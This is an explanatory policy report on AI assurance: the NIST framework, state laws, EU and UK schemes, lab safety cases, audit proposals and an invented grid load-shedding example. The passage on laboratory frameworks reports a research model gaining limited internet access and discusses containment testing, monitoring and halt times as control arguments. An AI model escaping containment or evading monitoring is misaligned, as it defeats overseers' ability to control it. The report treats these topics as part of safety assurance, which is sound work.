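Where the law names no technical standard, companies rely mainly on voluntary frameworks, government testing programmes, codes of practice and their own safety policies. Some laws give these indirect force by protecting companies that follow them or by requiring companies to publish what they follow. Assurance of the largest general-purpose AI models depends heavily on such arrangements because the European Commission has cited no harmonised standard for these models.

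### The NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide to managing AI risk, for organisations of any size in any sector. It has four functions, which the hiring-software company from an earlier section might use like this:

- *Govern* covers policies and responsibilities across the organisation. The company decides who can stop the release of a new version.
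- *Map* means working out the context and the possible harms. The company learns that some employers reject low-ranked applicants automatically, although it designed the ranking as advice.
- *Measure* means testing and tracking the risks. The company compares how often equally qualified men and women reach the shortlist.
- *Manage* means acting on the results. The company retrains the model, or withdraws the ranking until it has fixed the problem.

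NIST's framework divides each function into categories and subcategories, but each company sets its own targets, as under ISO/IEC 42001. Companies can be certified against that standard, but neither NIST nor anyone it appoints certifies use of the framework. A supplier's claim that its product is "NIST compliant" is therefore hard to check. A buyer would learn more by asking which parts of the framework the supplier applied, to which system and with what results.

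NIST also publishes profiles, which adapt the framework to a technology or sector. It released the Generative AI Profile in July 2024 and a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026 (NIST, *AI Risk Management Framework*). KPMG (2026) describes a draft Cyber AI Profile, which extends NIST's cybersecurity framework to risks from AI. NIST expects organisations to use this profile alongside the AI framework.

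The main framework is under revision. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 text lists "fair with harmful biases managed" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and it isn't clear whether that wording will remain. Removing it wouldn't change discrimination law, so the hiring company would still have good reason to compare men's and women's results.

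### Following a framework as a legal defence

A voluntary framework gains legal weight when a statute makes following it part of a defence. Texas has done this in its AI law, which the law firm DLA Piper (2025) lists as taking effect on 1 January 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a court cannot find a company liable if the company discovers its own violation through feedback, testing, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. The internal review counts only if the company "substantially complies" with the latest Generative AI Profile or another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risk.

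DLA Piper's shortened quotation of the provision makes substantial compliance look like a defence by itself. The full sentence, though awkwardly worded, ties compliance to discovering a violation. A company that followed the profile closely but first heard of a violation from the attorney general would probably have a weak case under this provision.

The defence may also help less often than it seems. Texas forbids people to develop or deploy AI with the *intent* to discriminate unlawfully, and unequal results alone don't prove intent. If the hiring software ranks women too low by accident, the company has probably not broken this law and needs no defence. If its managers intended the result, they already knew about it and are unlikely to have discovered it through an internal review. The defence could help if one engineer had secretly made the software discriminate. It could also help a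 clinic that forgot to tell patients it was using AI in their treatment, since the duty to tell them doesn't depend on intent.

In many cases, fixing the violation is easier for a company than relying on the framework defence. The attorney general must give 60 days' notice before suing, and can't sue a company that fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat. The framework defence is therefore most valuable for violations that can't be fixed, which carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 each.

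Colorado planned a stricter version. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) gave a defence to a company that discovered and cured a violation, if it otherwise complied with both the latest NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001. A company could instead comply with another recognised framework that was at least as strict as the law, or one that the attorney general had designated. The company had to prove that it met these conditions, and the defence applied only to actions brought by the attorney general. The law also required companies that used high-risk AI to run a reasonable risk management programme, and it named either the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 as a guide to what was reasonable. A company could therefore have built an adequate programme on one document and later found that it needed both for the defence.

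No company seems to have had a chance to use this defence. The law was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court blocked its enforcement on 27 April while a legal challenge continued. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending challenge by x.AI delays it, according to *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

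Besides the defence, the replacement drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the annual impact assessments, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) names no NIST or ISO document. Developers must instead tell their business customers about intended uses, training data, known limitations and suitable human review. Those customers must explain an adverse decision within 30 days and, where commercially reasonable, have a trained person with the authority to overturn the decision reconsider it.

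| | Texas | Colorado, 2024 law | Colorado, 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents named | NIST's Generative AI Profile, or another recognised framework | NIST's framework together with ISO/IEC 42001, or an alternative | None |
| Role of the framework | Needed only for the defence based on internal review | Needed for every form of the defence | None |
| Must the company cure the violation? | Not for this defence | Yes | Usually has 60 days to do so before the attorney general can sue |

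Colorado's new duties may help a rejected applicant more than the old defence did, because the applicant directly receives a notice and a human review. But the law no longer requires the employer to look for unfairness across all applicants, and an applicant who gets a clear explanation still can't tell whether the software treats similar people the same way.

Both the Texas law and Colorado's 2024 law refer to the latest version of a NIST document. This avoids the problem California had when its rules on driverless cars cited an edition that SAE soon replaced. It also lets NIST, a federal agency, change the conditions for a legal defence under state law without a vote in the state legislature.

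### Britain's assurance market

The British government chose to rely on existing regulators for AI and to encourage a market of firms that assess it. In 2024 DSIT, the department responsible for technology, estimated that 524 firms, only 84 of them specialists, supplied AI assurance in the United Kingdom and contributed about £1 billion a year to the economy.

Buyers in such a market may struggle to tell good assessors from bad ones. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) lists this as one of four obstacles, along with a shortage of skills, assessors' limited access to information about AI systems, and too little innovation in methods. DSIT planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and terms for access to information. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

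The department considered certifying individual professionals, certifying assurance processes and accrediting firms. It favoured starting with the professionals, partly because an accreditation body needs a settled standard to check a firm against. This order makes sense while the standards are immature, but two certified assessors could still test the same hiring software, one with real applications and the other with invented ones, and reach opposite conclusions without either breaking the code of ethics.

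### Singapore's testing pilot

Singapore has focused more on running tests. In 2022 its government launched AI Verify, a testing framework and software toolkit, and later handed development to a foundation with industry members. In 2023 Singapore and NIST published a mapping between AI Verify and the NIST framework, so a company can reuse work done for one to follow the other.

In February 2025 Singapore began its Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 16 specialist testing firms with 17 organisations using generative AI in real applications. The pilot's report, published that May, concluded that testers had to work out which risks mattered in each application, that suitable test data rarely existed beforehand, and that checking only the final output could miss faults inside a system with several steps.

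The report also supported using one language model to judge another's output, with caution. Suppose a hospital's AI summarises 1,000 patient records and makes a serious error in 20 of them. A model acting as judge catches 15 of the 20 but also wrongly flags 49 of the 980 good summaries. The 64 flags suggest an error rate of 6.4 per cent, when the true rate is 2 per cent, and five summaries with serious errors still pass. The hospital could discover this only if doctors checked a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged summaries.

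The pilot covered seventeen applications, enough to reveal common practical problems. It couldn't measure how much testing improves safety, because the participants volunteered and there was no comparison group of untested applications. Singapore used the lessons in a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The kit is closer to a recommended practice than to a standard, and its draft covered four risks: false statements, undesirable content, data leaks, and vulnerability to prompts that attackers design to cause misbehaviour.

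### What signing the EU code gives a provider

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, and more duties on those whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. In place of a harmonised standard, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025, drafted by independent experts. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

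A provider that signs and follows the code has a recognised way to show that it meets these duties. The Commission has said it will focus on checking whether signatories follow the code, and it can take their commitments into account when setting fines. A provider that does not sign has to show that its own methods are adequate, and can expect more questions about them.

Signing the code does not give a provider the presumption of conformity that following a cited standard would. The code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance". It covers only the duties attached to models, so if the hiring-software company builds its product on a signatory's model, it still has to meet the high-risk requirements for its own system.

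Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing shows that a provider accepted the code's terms, but it is weak evidence of how careful the provider is. A provider that refused could still have good methods, although outsiders would have less to check them against.

Measure 8.1 of the safety and security chapter requires a signatory to define who oversees systemic risk, who manages it, who supports and monitors that work, and who provides assurance about it. Those who provide assurance report to the part of the company's management that supervises the executives, or to another suitable independent body, on whether the company's risk processes are adequate. The assurance must be internal and, "as appropriate", external.

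Suppose a laboratory tests a model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, then trains it for another month before release. An internal auditor might notice that the test results are for an older version. Under Measure 8.1, that finding should go to the supervisory body, so a product manager who wants to release on time couldn't simply set it aside.

The auditor would still be an employee, so the assessment would be first-party. The words "as appropriate" leave the company a lot of room to decide that it doesn't need an outsider. Another part of the chapter partly makes up for this by generally requiring independent external evaluators to test the model itself. There are exceptions, for example if a signatory looks for qualified evaluators and can't find any. External evaluators might test only the version they receive, so they wouldn't necessarily discover the extra month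 of training.

### California makes developers publish their methods

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, which have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

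The law doesn't list the documents that count or require a developer to adopt any particular one. A developer could reasonably write, if it were true, that it uses ISO/IEC 42001 for its management system and finds no existing standard adequate for testing biological risks.

Once the developer has published a framework, however, it must follow that framework and not make materially false or misleading statements about doing so. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law makes a company's own promises legally binding, much as a purchase contract can make a recommended practice binding.

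This gives a cautious legal department a reason to keep the promises vague. "We test every model with two outside laboratories before release" would help the public, but the company could break that promise by accident much more easily than "We use third parties where appropriate". Publication partly counters this, because journalists, customers and rival laboratories can see which companies have committed to less. The fine is a weaker pressure, because $1 million is 0.2 per cent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and far less for the largest developers.

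An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks but does not require an independent audit of the framework.

### Laboratories' frameworks and safety cases

Leading laboratories began writing safety frameworks before any law required them to. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish frameworks for severe risks. In most of these frameworks, the company defines a dangerous level of capability, tests whether a model has reached it, and commits to stronger safeguards if it has.

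Suppose the threshold is the ability to give a novice substantial help with making a biological weapon. The company has to decide what "substantial" means, which test would reveal it, and how much margin to leave for abilities the test missed. It also decides whether its own answers are good enough, and it has no document like DO-178C to follow.

A safety case makes that reasoning easier to examine. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and colleagues, 2024) sorts arguments that an advanced model is safe into four kinds. An *inability* argument is that the model can't cause a catastrophe even if it tries. A *control* argument relies on outside measures, such as monitoring, to stop it. A *trustworthiness* argument is that the model would behave well even though it could do harm. A *deference* argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers that have earned people's trust.

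The inability argument is probably the easiest to support with tests, but it stops working as models improve. If a new model can plan a cyberattack that its predecessor couldn't, the developer needs a different argument, perhaps about monitoring, and a different kind of evidence, because rerunning the same tests can't make the old safety case valid again.

OpenAI has adopted safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It reviews a model before staff can use it outside the research team, and again before public release. OpenAI made these changes after a research model gained limited access to the internet. After that incident, it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models continually look for ways out, and can stop a job's output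 within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

These measures could support a claim such as "no model can reach the internet during training". If strong models repeatedly failed to escape, that would be useful evidence, like the forklift's 3,000 encounters without a miss. But the argument also needs a reason to believe that the attackers are good enough, because a model in training may become more capable than any finished model that tested its containment. The 35 seconds also start only when the order is given, so the figure means little unless a person or a monitor notices the problem quickly.

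OpenAI chooses the claims, gathers the evidence and decides whether it is sufficient. In aviation, the regulator would decide whether the evidence is sufficient. OpenAI is willing to stop its own training for eleven days, so it evidently takes some of these risks seriously, but outsiders can't check most of its reasoning without access to the safety case.

### Proposals for independent audits

Independent auditors could ask whether a laboratory follows its own framework, and whether the framework is good enough. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) concentrates on the first question. A reviewer could start immediately, because the laboratory has already written the criteria. If the framework promises a test after every major round of training, the reviewer can compare the dates of the tests with those of the training rounds. But a laboratory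 with a weak framework could pass easily, just as a forklift maker with a lax target can earn a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a broader kind of audit. Auditors with secure access to a developer's unpublished information would verify its claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is an audit of limited length, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. The paper recommends the lowest level as the baseline for frontier AI and the second as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

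The levels would help readers see how much confidence an audit deserves. "An outside firm reviewed our model" could mean a week with a public version or six months with internal records, and a level would distinguish the two. The levels wouldn't define what counts as a dangerous result, so the scheme still depends on standards that mostly don't exist.

### Is the science too young to standardise?

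Many researchers doubt that anyone can write those standards yet. Apollo Research, which tests AI models, argued in *We Need a Science of Evals* (2024) that AI evaluation lacked the rigour to support important decisions. One problem is that small choices by the tester can change the result. Sclar and colleagues (2023) found that changing only the format of a prompt could move one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. That model is long out of date, and newer ones may be less sensitive, but an auditor would need evidence of this before relying on a single format.

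A bad standard could also do lasting damage. If a law or a buyer accepted a weak test for biological risk, developers would have a reason to optimise for it and less reason to look for dangers it doesn't cover. The committee might then take years to replace the test, which would meanwhile be applied to models nobody had imagined when it was written.

Supporters of early standards can reply that a standard can be useful without setting a threshold. Suppose a developer gives 100 novices access to a model and 100 others only a search engine. Twelve people in the first group and eight in the second complete a difficult laboratory task. The developer could truthfully report either that the model raised the success rate by half or that the difference was not statistically significant, since the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about four percentage points to a rise of about twelve.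 A standard could require the developer to publish the counts and the range, say which version of the model it tested, and state whether the model's safeguards were switched on.

NIST is starting with roughly this kind of guidance. In *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), it invited comments in late November on a draft about measuring uplift, which is how much a system adds to what people could do without it. "SI" apparently stands for "super intelligence", NIST's term for its AI work on the topic page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026). A draft on best practices is far from a requirement, which seems right for a method that is still developing.

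The objection is strongest against fixed pass marks and much weaker against rules about records, versions and auditors' access. Researchers can agree without a mature science of evaluation that a laboratory should test the version of a model it is going to release, and that it should give outside auditors the results of failed tests as well as successful ones. Common rules on these points would also help the science mature, because researchers could compare results from different laboratories.

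## How do the documents fit together on one project?

A company that builds a high-risk AI system usually needs one document to organise its work and several others for the details, because no single document covers a whole project. The documents depend on one another in six main ways:

| What one document does for another | Real pair | Consequence for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Supplies definitions | ISO/IEC 17000 for the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, which copies its definition of an object of conformity assessment | A later change to ISO/IEC 17000 would not alter the copied text |
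| Is required by reference | prEN 18283, on bias, for prEN 18284, on datasets | Nobody can conform to prEN 18284 without the parts of prEN 18283 that it makes compulsory |
| Adds detail for a sector | ISO 26262, on road vehicles, for IEC 61508 | A carmaker can work mainly from ISO 26262 |
| Provides a test method | ISO/IEC 23282, on evaluating language systems, for the testing clause of EN 18286 | The company can choose another suitable method |
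| Governs the auditors | ISO/IEC 42006 for certification to ISO/IEC 42001 | The certifier has to follow it, but the company doesn't |
| Supports a legal presumption | EN 18286 for the AI Act | The benefit lasts only while the citation stays in the Official Journal |

A compulsory reference is the tightest link between two documents. CEN's October draft of EN 18286 contains none, so a company could conform to it without buying any other European standard. But according to the draft's legal annex, the standard covers the Act's risk management requirement only if the company also has a risk management system that complies with Article 9. In practice, the company needs prEN 18228 or an equally good method of its own.

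References by number can also be wrong. The draft's clause on changes cites prEN 18288 for the rules on accepting risks. Portail Qualité lists that number as a classification of computer-vision tasks, so the intended reference was evidently prEN 18228. The draft also cites prEN 18229-2 for testing accuracy, but by July 2026 that number belonged to a draft on transparency. The published edition may have corrected both references, but anyone ordering one of these documents should still check the title as well as the number.

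### An invented load-shedding system

An electricity network has to keep supply and demand almost equal. If a large power station suddenly stops, the network's frequency falls. If it falls too far, other power stations disconnect to protect their equipment and a blackout spreads. Network operators can prevent this by shedding load, which means cutting off some customers so that the rest keep their supply. Conventional relays do this when the frequency falls to fixed limits.

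In this example, an invented company, the supplier, sells a machine-learning system for the same job in Europe. The system reads measurements from across the network, predicts whether the frequency will collapse or a line will overheat, and disconnects the smallest group of districts needed to prevent it. The supplier buys its sensors from another firm and plans to sell the system to a network operator in March 2028. All the project's figures are also invented.

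### Is the system high-risk?

An AI system used in supplying electricity is high-risk under Annex III of the AI Act if its provider intends it to be a safety component. Under the European Union's July 2026 amendments, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system that only makes the network cheaper or more convenient to run is excluded, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

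The load-shedding system appears to qualify on both grounds. It is meant to stop lines from overheating, and a mistaken disconnection could cut power to someone who relies on a ventilator at home.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are narrower. Their test is whether a system directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and none of their examples involves load shedding. The supplier could argue that its system mainly protects the continuity of supply, but it would be unwise to rely on this argument. An overheated line is physical damage, and the guidelines date from May, before the new definition, which doesn't mention physical integrity.

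The Commission's examples for electricity are hard to reconcile. It counts a system that detects anomalies as high-risk if the system supports decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. But it excludes a system that detects anomalies in grid data so that a human operator can check them. It also excludes one that warns the control centre of a coming outage, even though staff might then switch loads to prevent it. The AI Act Service Desk's *Critical Infrastructure*, a Commission web page, repeats these examples without explaining the difference.

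The supplier can't avoid the classification just by having an engineer approve each disconnection, because the Commission states that human involvement doesn't change a system's intended purpose.

A backup might make more difference, because the Commission would consider whether another system could prevent the harm. The operator may keep its conventional relays, which could act if the AI system shed too little load. They couldn't prevent a needless disconnection, so they would cover only one of the two ways the system can fail.

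The draft guidelines add the condition that the system is high-risk only if a member state has identified the organisation using it as a "critical entity" under a separate directive on resilience. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing, points out that the same system would fall outside the high-risk rules if its operator weren't a critical entity. The supplier can't easily check the operator's status, because operators don't have to disclose it to their suppliers. An operator can instead use the purchase contract to require compliance with the high-risk rules.

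The supplier is therefore better off treating the system as high-risk from the start. If it designs the system for ordinary operators and a critical operator later wants to buy it, the supplier might have to reconstruct years of missing records.

### From scoping to operation

The operator's purchase contract requires the supplier to follow DNV-RP-0671, hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and obtain an independent functional safety assessment. The project then looks like this:

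| Stage | Documents | Result | Who checks it | Why the supplier does it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | AI Act, DNV-RP-0671 | Intended purpose, classification and claims about the system | Supplier's lawyers and the operator | Law for the purpose and classification, contract for the claims |
| Organising the work | EN 18286 | Quality management system | Supplier's internal auditors | Law requires the system; the supplier chose the standard |
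| Certifying the company | ISO/IEC 42001 | Certificate | Accredited certifier | Contract |
| Assessing possible harm | prEN 18228, ISO/IEC 42005 | Risk file and impact assessment | Supplier's risk managers | Law for managing risks; choice for the impact assessment and both documents |
| Buying sensors | Written supply agreement | Guaranteed accuracy and speed, with access to technical information | Supplier, by testing samples | Law for the agreement on information and access, contract for the rest |
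| Collecting evidence | ISO/IEC 5259, 4213, 24029, 25059 and 42119 | Data records and a test report | Engineers outside the development team, then the operator | Law requires testing; the supplier chose the methods |
| Functional safety | IEC 61508 | Assessment of the whole protection function | Independent assessor | Contract |
| Going on sale | AI Act | Technical documentation, declaration of conformity and CE marking | Supplier; authorities may check later | Law |
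| Operation | EN 18286 | Monitoring results, logs and incident reports | Supplier, operator and authorities | Law for the work; the supplier chose the standard |

The law often requires the work without requiring the supplier to follow a particular document. For example, the supplier must manage risks, but it can do so without prEN 18228 if it forgoes any presumption of conformity.

The strictest outside checks in this example come from the contract. Under the AI Act, the supplier assesses its own system before sale, because notified bodies have no role in assessing the critical infrastructure systems listed in Annex III. The operator, however, requires a certifier for the company and an independent assessor for the protection function.

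The impact assessment is voluntary because the Act's duty to assess effects on fundamental rights doesn't apply to critical infrastructure. The assessment could still reveal a problem the engineers have missed. A system that always disconnects the smallest sufficient group of districts may keep choosing the same district, perhaps because its demand is easy to predict. Its residents would lose power repeatedly, even though the average number of customers cut off across the network stayed low. The supplier might respond by limiting how often the system can choose any one district.

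The supplier and the sensor maker need a written agreement because the amended Act requires one between the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its components. It must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Most free and open-source components are exempt. The firms could put their DNV assurance contract in the same agreement. For example, the sensor maker might guarantee that every measurement arrives within 50 milliseconds, and the supplier might design its model to tolerate delays of up to 60.

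The system is also a connected product under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. If the supplier meets that law's essential requirements and its declaration of conformity covers them, authorities treat the system as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. The supplier could then do without prEN 18282.

None of the European AI standards covers the electrical engineering. CEN-CENELEC describe EN 18286 as not specific to any sector, so it contains no guidance on relays or frequency limits. The supplier has to find that guidance in the operator's technical rules and in electricity law, which would apply even if the system contained no AI.

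Once the system is running, the supplier must collect and review data about its performance. The October draft of EN 18286 requires the supplier to know which version each customer has, and to link that version to its technical documentation. If the system causes a serious and irreversible disruption of the network, the AI Act requires the supplier to report it to the authorities within two days of learning of it. With so little time, the supplier needs to know already which version was running.

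### Where the evidence comes from

Under the October draft, the supplier has to write a test plan with numerical limits for acceptance, or other measures that somebody can verify. The draft doesn't supply the limits. Five international standards or series can help the supplier decide what to measure and how:

- ISO/IEC 25059 provides a quality model, a structured list of characteristics that a good AI system might need. For load shedding, these include correct decisions, robustness and a way for people to intervene. The list helps the team notice a characteristic it has forgotten, such as whether the control room can switch the system off.
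- The ISO/IEC 5259 series covers data quality, including how to measure and manage it. The supplier could check how many of its records come from winter evenings, when demand is high, and how many have missing measurements.
- The ISO/IEC 42119 series deals with testing AI. It helps the supplier turn the risks into a set of tests, including tests of the data and the model as well as the finished system.
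- ISO/IEC 4213 covers measures of performance. It is useful here because the obvious measure is misleading. If only 100 of 3,000 simulated disturbances call for load shedding, a model that never disconnects anybody makes the right decision in almost 97 per cent of them.
- The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. One approach is to add small errors to the measurements and see whether the decision changes. Another uses mathematical proof to show that no error within a stated range can change it, although this is difficult for large networks.

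Portail Qualité lists the data and robustness series as published. It lists the other three as under development in July, although ISO and IEC had already published earlier editions of 4213 and 25059. The supplier's contract should therefore name the editions it uses.

All five documents leave the supplier to settle the most important number, which is how often the model may make the wrong decision. They can help the supplier measure how often it does, but the supplier still has to agree on an acceptable rate with the operator.

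### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose the two companies agree that the model should fail in fewer than one in 1,000 disturbances. A failure means shedding too little load to protect the network, or disconnecting customers who could safely have stayed connected. The supplier runs 3,000 simulated disturbances, and the model handles all of them correctly.

The arithmetic is the same as for the forklift's 3,000 encounters, but this time it gives the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate, *p*:

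(1 − *p*)^3000 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 0.0998 per cent

A shortcut is to divide three by the number of tests, which gives 0.1 per cent here, just meeting the target. With one failure, the bound would rise to about 0.16 per cent and the supplier would need more tests.

As with the forklift, the tests have to be independent and representative. Independence is difficult because serious disturbances are rare. Suppose the supplier has records of only 60, and its simulator makes 50 slightly different versions of each. If the model gets one version right, it will probably get the other 49 right too. In the worst case, all 50 succeed or fail together, so the 3,000 simulated tests are equivalent to only 60 independent ones. Passing all 60 gives an upper bound of about 4.9 per cent on the failure rate, almost 50 times the bound from 3,000 independent tests.

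The problem is worse for the disturbances that matter most, because the 100 tests that call for load shedding might all come from two of the 60 records. One hundred independent successes would give a bound of about 3 per cent, but if the tests count as only two, the bound is about 78 per cent, which is almost uninformative.

Representative tests are hard to assemble because the network keeps changing. A ten-year-old record may come from a network with fewer solar panels and more large power stations. The supplier could leave out old records, but it would then have even fewer independent ones. It could add disturbances from other countries, but their networks may behave differently.

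Simulating another 30,000 versions of the same 60 disturbances would bring the simple formula's bound to about 0.009 per cent, but the supplier would know little more than before. The supplier would do better to have electrical engineers design different kinds of disturbance, and to run the model alongside the conventional relays for a year without letting it disconnect anybody. That year might contain no serious disturbance, but it would show how often the model would have disconnected customers needlessly.

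### Using one test report several times

The supplier doesn't need a new test for every document. The same report can serve several, but none of them asks for quite what it contains:

| Document | What the test report contributes | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | A measured level of accuracy to declare in the instructions | Evidence of robustness and cybersecurity |
| EN 18286, October draft | Results to compare with the limits in the test plan | Validation that those limits suit the system's intended purpose |
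| ISO/IEC 42001 | One record that the company tested a release | Evidence that it does so for other releases and acts on the results |
| DNV-RP-0671 | Evidence for the claim about the model | Reasons to trust the simulator, and evidence about the sensors and circuit breakers |
| IEC 61508 | An estimate of how often the model fails when the network needs it | Hardware failures, and suitable methods for developing the whole protection function |
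| Purchase contract | A result for the agreed failure rate | Tests with the operator's own equipment |

The supplier can make the report more reusable by recording the model version, the sources of the simulated disturbances and every failed test alongside the final percentage. An assessor can then judge whether the report fits another purpose. If the supplier records only "99.9 per cent reliable", each assessor will have to ask for the same details or order a new test.

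Reuse also spreads mistakes. If the simulated circuit breakers open faster than real ones, the error affects the declared accuracy, the DNV claim and the contract test. There would then seem to be evidence under three documents that the system works, but all of it would come from one faulty simulation. The functional safety assessor might be the first to notice, if the assessment includes timing a real breaker.

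### What changes when the supplier retrains the model?

A year after installation, the operator connects several large batteries, which can feed power into the network within a fraction of a second. The old model doesn't account for them and sometimes disconnects customers when the batteries would have been enough. The supplier collects new measurements, retrains the model and prepares version 2.

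The 3,000 tests described a network without the batteries, so the evidence for version 1 was already out of date before the retraining. The supplier now has to go back through its claims, records and certificates:

| Item | What has to happen |
|---|---|
| Claim about the failure rate | Test version 2, because the result for version 1 doesn't carry over |
| Simulator | Check that it represents the batteries correctly |
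| Data records | Document the new measurements and check their quality |
| Robustness results | Repeat them for the new model |
| Sensor tests | Reuse them if the sensors and the demands on them are unchanged |
| Risk file | Look for new risks, such as a model that waits for batteries that turn out to be empty |
| Documentation and instructions | Update them, and keep the old ones for customers who still have version 1 |
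| Declaration of conformity | Carry out a new conformity assessment if the change is a substantial modification |
| Functional safety assessment | Ask the assessor which parts the change affects |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Nothing immediately; auditors may examine the retraining at their next visit |
| Purchase contract | Repeat the operator's acceptance tests if the contract requires it |

The legal consequences depend mainly on whether the retraining is a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The purpose is still to protect the network, so the supplier has to find out whether version 2 still meets the Act's requirements. It needs most of the new evidence before it can tell whether the modification is substantial.

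The supplier could have prepared for this. The October draft describes how a provider can set out changes in advance, specify the data, tests and limits for each update, and assess the risks. For systems that keep learning while in use, the Act expressly excludes such pre-determined changes from substantial modifications. This model learns only when engineers retrain it, so the supplier would have to rely on the general definition of a substantial modification, which also excludes changes the supplier foresaw or planned. A plan for adding each year's measurements would probably cover ordinary retraining, but it might not cover a new kind of equipment that nobody had mentioned.

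A plan of this kind also needs to limit the total change. Suppose it allows each monthly update to disconnect up to 2 per cent more customers than the previous version. Every update could pass, but after a year the system could disconnect almost 27 per cent more customers than the version the supplier first assessed. The draft suggests assessing the cumulative effect of planned changes. The simplest way to do this is to compare each new version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

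The supplier can decide that a change is not substantial without approval from anyone outside the company, and it has an incentive to do so because it avoids a new assessment. An authority could later disagree, and the supplier's main defence would then be its records. The operator can reduce the risk through a contract that requires the supplier to give notice of every retraining and gives the operator the right to see the test results before installation.

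If the engineers used some of the original test disturbances to improve version 2, a clean record on those tests is much weaker evidence. New tests can also mislead if the engineers try many models. Suppose they train 20 candidates, each of which fails in one disturbance in 1,000, and give each its own 3,000 independent tests. The chance that at least one candidate passes all its tests is about 64 per cent. The engineers could pick that one and report an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its failure rate, although it is no better than the other 19. They should instead choose a candidate first, then test it on disturbances that nobody used in making the choice.

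The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate remains valid even if version 2 is worse, so an operator could easily assume that somebody has checked the new model. It would be safer to go back to the conventional relays until the tests of version 2 are finished, provided engineers first check the relay settings against the new batteries. The relays may cut off more customers than necessary, but the operator knows at what frequency they will act.

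## Does following the documents make AI systems safer?

Nobody has shown that following the documents makes AI systems safer. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared the harm done by AI systems whose makers followed an assurance standard with that done by similar systems whose makers didn't. The closest evidence is about older certificates for environmental management and workplace safety, which seem to bring moderate improvements on average. There is less evidence on assurance cases. New York City's compulsory audits of hiring software have produced too few public reports to show whether they reduced discrimination.

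### What would count as evidence?

A useful study would compare outcomes people care about, such as injuries or unfair rejections, in two groups of companies that are alike except that one group followed the document. Ideally, researchers would choose at random which companies follow it. In practice, companies decide for themselves, and careful companies, which would probably have had fewer accidents anyway, may be more likely to seek a certificate. Because of this effect, called selection, a simple comparison can make the certificate look more effective than it is.

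Suppose that warehouses with a safety certificate have 3.6 injuries a year per 100 workers, a third fewer than the 5.4 in warehouses without one. Before any of them applied for the certificate, their rate was 5.0, against 6.0 for the others. The uncertified warehouses' rate has since fallen by 10 per cent, so the certified warehouses would probably have reached 4.5 without the certificate. Only the further fall from 4.5 to 3.6, which is 20 per cent, should be attributed to the certificate.

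This kind of comparison, called difference-in-differences, can still mislead. If a new manager applied for the certificate and also replaced the old forklifts, the estimated effect of the certificate would include the effect of the new forklifts.

Research on ISO/IEC 42001 hasn't yet established whether following it makes AI systems safer. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a way of scoring AI risks, cites two studies that reported gains in resilience, reputation and customer trust, among other benefits, after organisations in logistics and clinics adopted the standard. A certificate could easily improve a company's reputation without any change in its models. According to *LAAF* (2026), a paper on accountability for language-model applications, evidence on adoption "remains thin" because accredited certification began only in 2024–2025.

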